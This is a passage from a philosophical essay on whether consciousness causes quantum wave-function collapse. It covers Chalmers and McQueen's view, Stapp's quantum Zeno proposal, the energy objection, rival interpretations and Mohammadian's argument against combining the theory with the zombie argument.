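If the theory is true, experience has physical effects. Suppose the woman's brain is in a superposition of a state that would lead her to say "I see red" and one that would lead her to say "I see blue". When her experience collapses into an experience of red, her brain collapses with it, and she says "I see red". Similarly, the experience of choosing to lift her left hand could determine which hand she lifts.

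This causal role is smaller than it seems, because the results still follow the Born rule. Suppose that the wave function of the woman's brain gives a 90% chance that she takes her hand off the radiator. Her pain may cause the collapse, and so help to settle whether she moves, but the chance stays at 90%, as it would if something else had caused the collapse. James's question about why burning hurts also remains, since a pleasant feeling that resisted superposition equally well would have had the same effect.

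Chalmers and McQueen concede most of this. They describe a world of "quantum zombies", in which the brain states that go with experience in our world resist superposition on their own, without experience. These zombies would behave as we do. Chalmers and McQueen reply that experience is still the cause in our world, even if something else could have taken its place. That answers the charge that experience does nothing, but many people will still be disappointed, because they thought that pain made them more likely to pull away.

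Chalmers and McQueen accept that an ordinary computer with a generator of near-random numbers could simulate the whole process and produce the same patterns of behaviour. A robot without experience could use such a computer to converse and plan as well as a conscious being. It would behave differently only if physicists completely isolated it and put it in a superposition. The robot would stay in the superposition, and the physicists might in principle detect the interference, whereas a conscious being's superposition would collapse. So even if consciousness collapses the wave function, intelligent behaviour doesn't require consciousness. The experiment also couldn't show that experience, rather than the brain state that always accompanies it, caused a collapse.

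Experience would have more influence on behaviour if it could change the probabilities of quantum outcomes. The physicist Henry Stapp proposes that the mind in effect puts a question to the brain, such as "Am I moving my finger?", and holds a favourable answer in place through the quantum Zeno effect. Cucu reports David Bourget's objection that if each attempt succeeds half the time and there is time for only two to five attempts, people would fail to do what they intended between 3% and 25% of the time. Stapp replied that the attempts might follow one another much faster. In his recent work he also allows outcomes to favour what the person values, which seems to violate the Born rule. Experiments support that rule very well, and if minds violated it, physicists should in principle be able to detect this in brains.

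### Energy and rival interpretations

A common objection to interactionism is that a non-physical mind could not move anything without violating the conservation of energy. Some dualists hoped that quantum mechanics would avoid this problem, but Cucu argues that it probably doesn't. Suppose a particle is in an equal superposition of having 1 and 3 units of energy. The average is 2, and the Schrödinger equation keeps it at 2. After a collapse, the particle has either 1 or 3.

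A dualist can answer that the average over many such particles is still 2, although some kinds of collapse would not preserve even the average. Cucu thinks a better answer is that energy is conserved only if the laws governing a system stay the same over time, and a mind that intervened would break that condition. Physicists also take seriously some theories in which collapse happens without minds and doesn't conserve energy. The energy objection therefore isn't decisive, but the heat that collapses tend to produce does limit the theory. Chalmers and McQueen mention a proposal to set limits on such heating by studying a German cave that stays at 9°C all year, and note that doing this for a conscious brain would be much harder.

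A more serious difficulty is that the measurement problem has other solutions. In the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, particles collapse at random without any observer. Collapse is extremely rare for a single particle but almost immediate for a large object, because it contains so many particles. On the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses, and each result occurs in its own branch of the universe. On hidden-variable theories, particles have definite positions all along. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff reverse Wigner's idea and hold that collapse causes consciousness.

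Chalmers and McQueen, who have considerable sympathy for many-worlds, reply that having rivals can't be a good reason to reject an interpretation, or we would have to reject them all. This is true, but a dualist who relies on collapse needs more than an interpretation that might be right. On most of the rival views, quantum mechanics has no gap for experience to fill, and no experiment so far favours the view that it has one.

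### Whether the zombie argument survives

Mohammadian argues in *If Consciousness Causes Collapse, the Zombie Argument Fails* that a dualist can't combine this theory with the zombie argument. A zombie world has no consciousness to cause collapse. If wave functions don't collapse there, experiments have different results than in our world. If collapses have a physical cause there, the zombie world contains physical causes that ours lacks. Either way, it is not a physical duplicate of our world. Chalmers has suggested a third possibility, that the same events happen in the zombie world without any cause.

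Mohammadian replies that the zombie world would then have an extra law of physics. Whenever a zombie's brain entered a superposition of the states that accompany experience in us, the superposition would collapse. Zombie physicists could use this regularity to explain collapses, predict new ones, and work out what would have happened under different conditions. Philosophers generally take a regularity that can be used in these ways to be a law of nature. In our world the same regularity is only a consequence of laws about consciousness. The two worlds therefore have different physical laws, and the zombie world is not a physical duplicate of ours.

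One might answer that the extra law doesn't matter, because experience depends on what happens in a brain, not on laws about collapse. Mohammadian thinks dualists would need a theory of consciousness to support this answer. If they chose a dualist theory because of the zombie argument, they couldn't use that theory to rescue the argument.

A better reply replaces the zombie with an inverted twin, who sees blue where we see red. Experience still causes collapse in the twin's world, so that world needs no extra law of physics. If the swap preserves the differences between experiences, collapses also happen at the same rate and with the same probabilities. The twin could therefore be an exact physical duplicate of someone in our world, and if such a twin is possible, physicalism is false.

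Mohammadian's argument doesn't help physicalists much, because it assumes that something non-physical causes collapse. If that is true, physicalism is already false. The argument does threaten one of the reasons for accepting that assumption. Chalmers and McQueen favour the view that experience itself, rather than the brain states that go with it, causes collapse, partly because there is already reason to think experience is fundamental. Someone who gave up the zombie argument would need another reason to think so, such as Jackson's argument about Mary.
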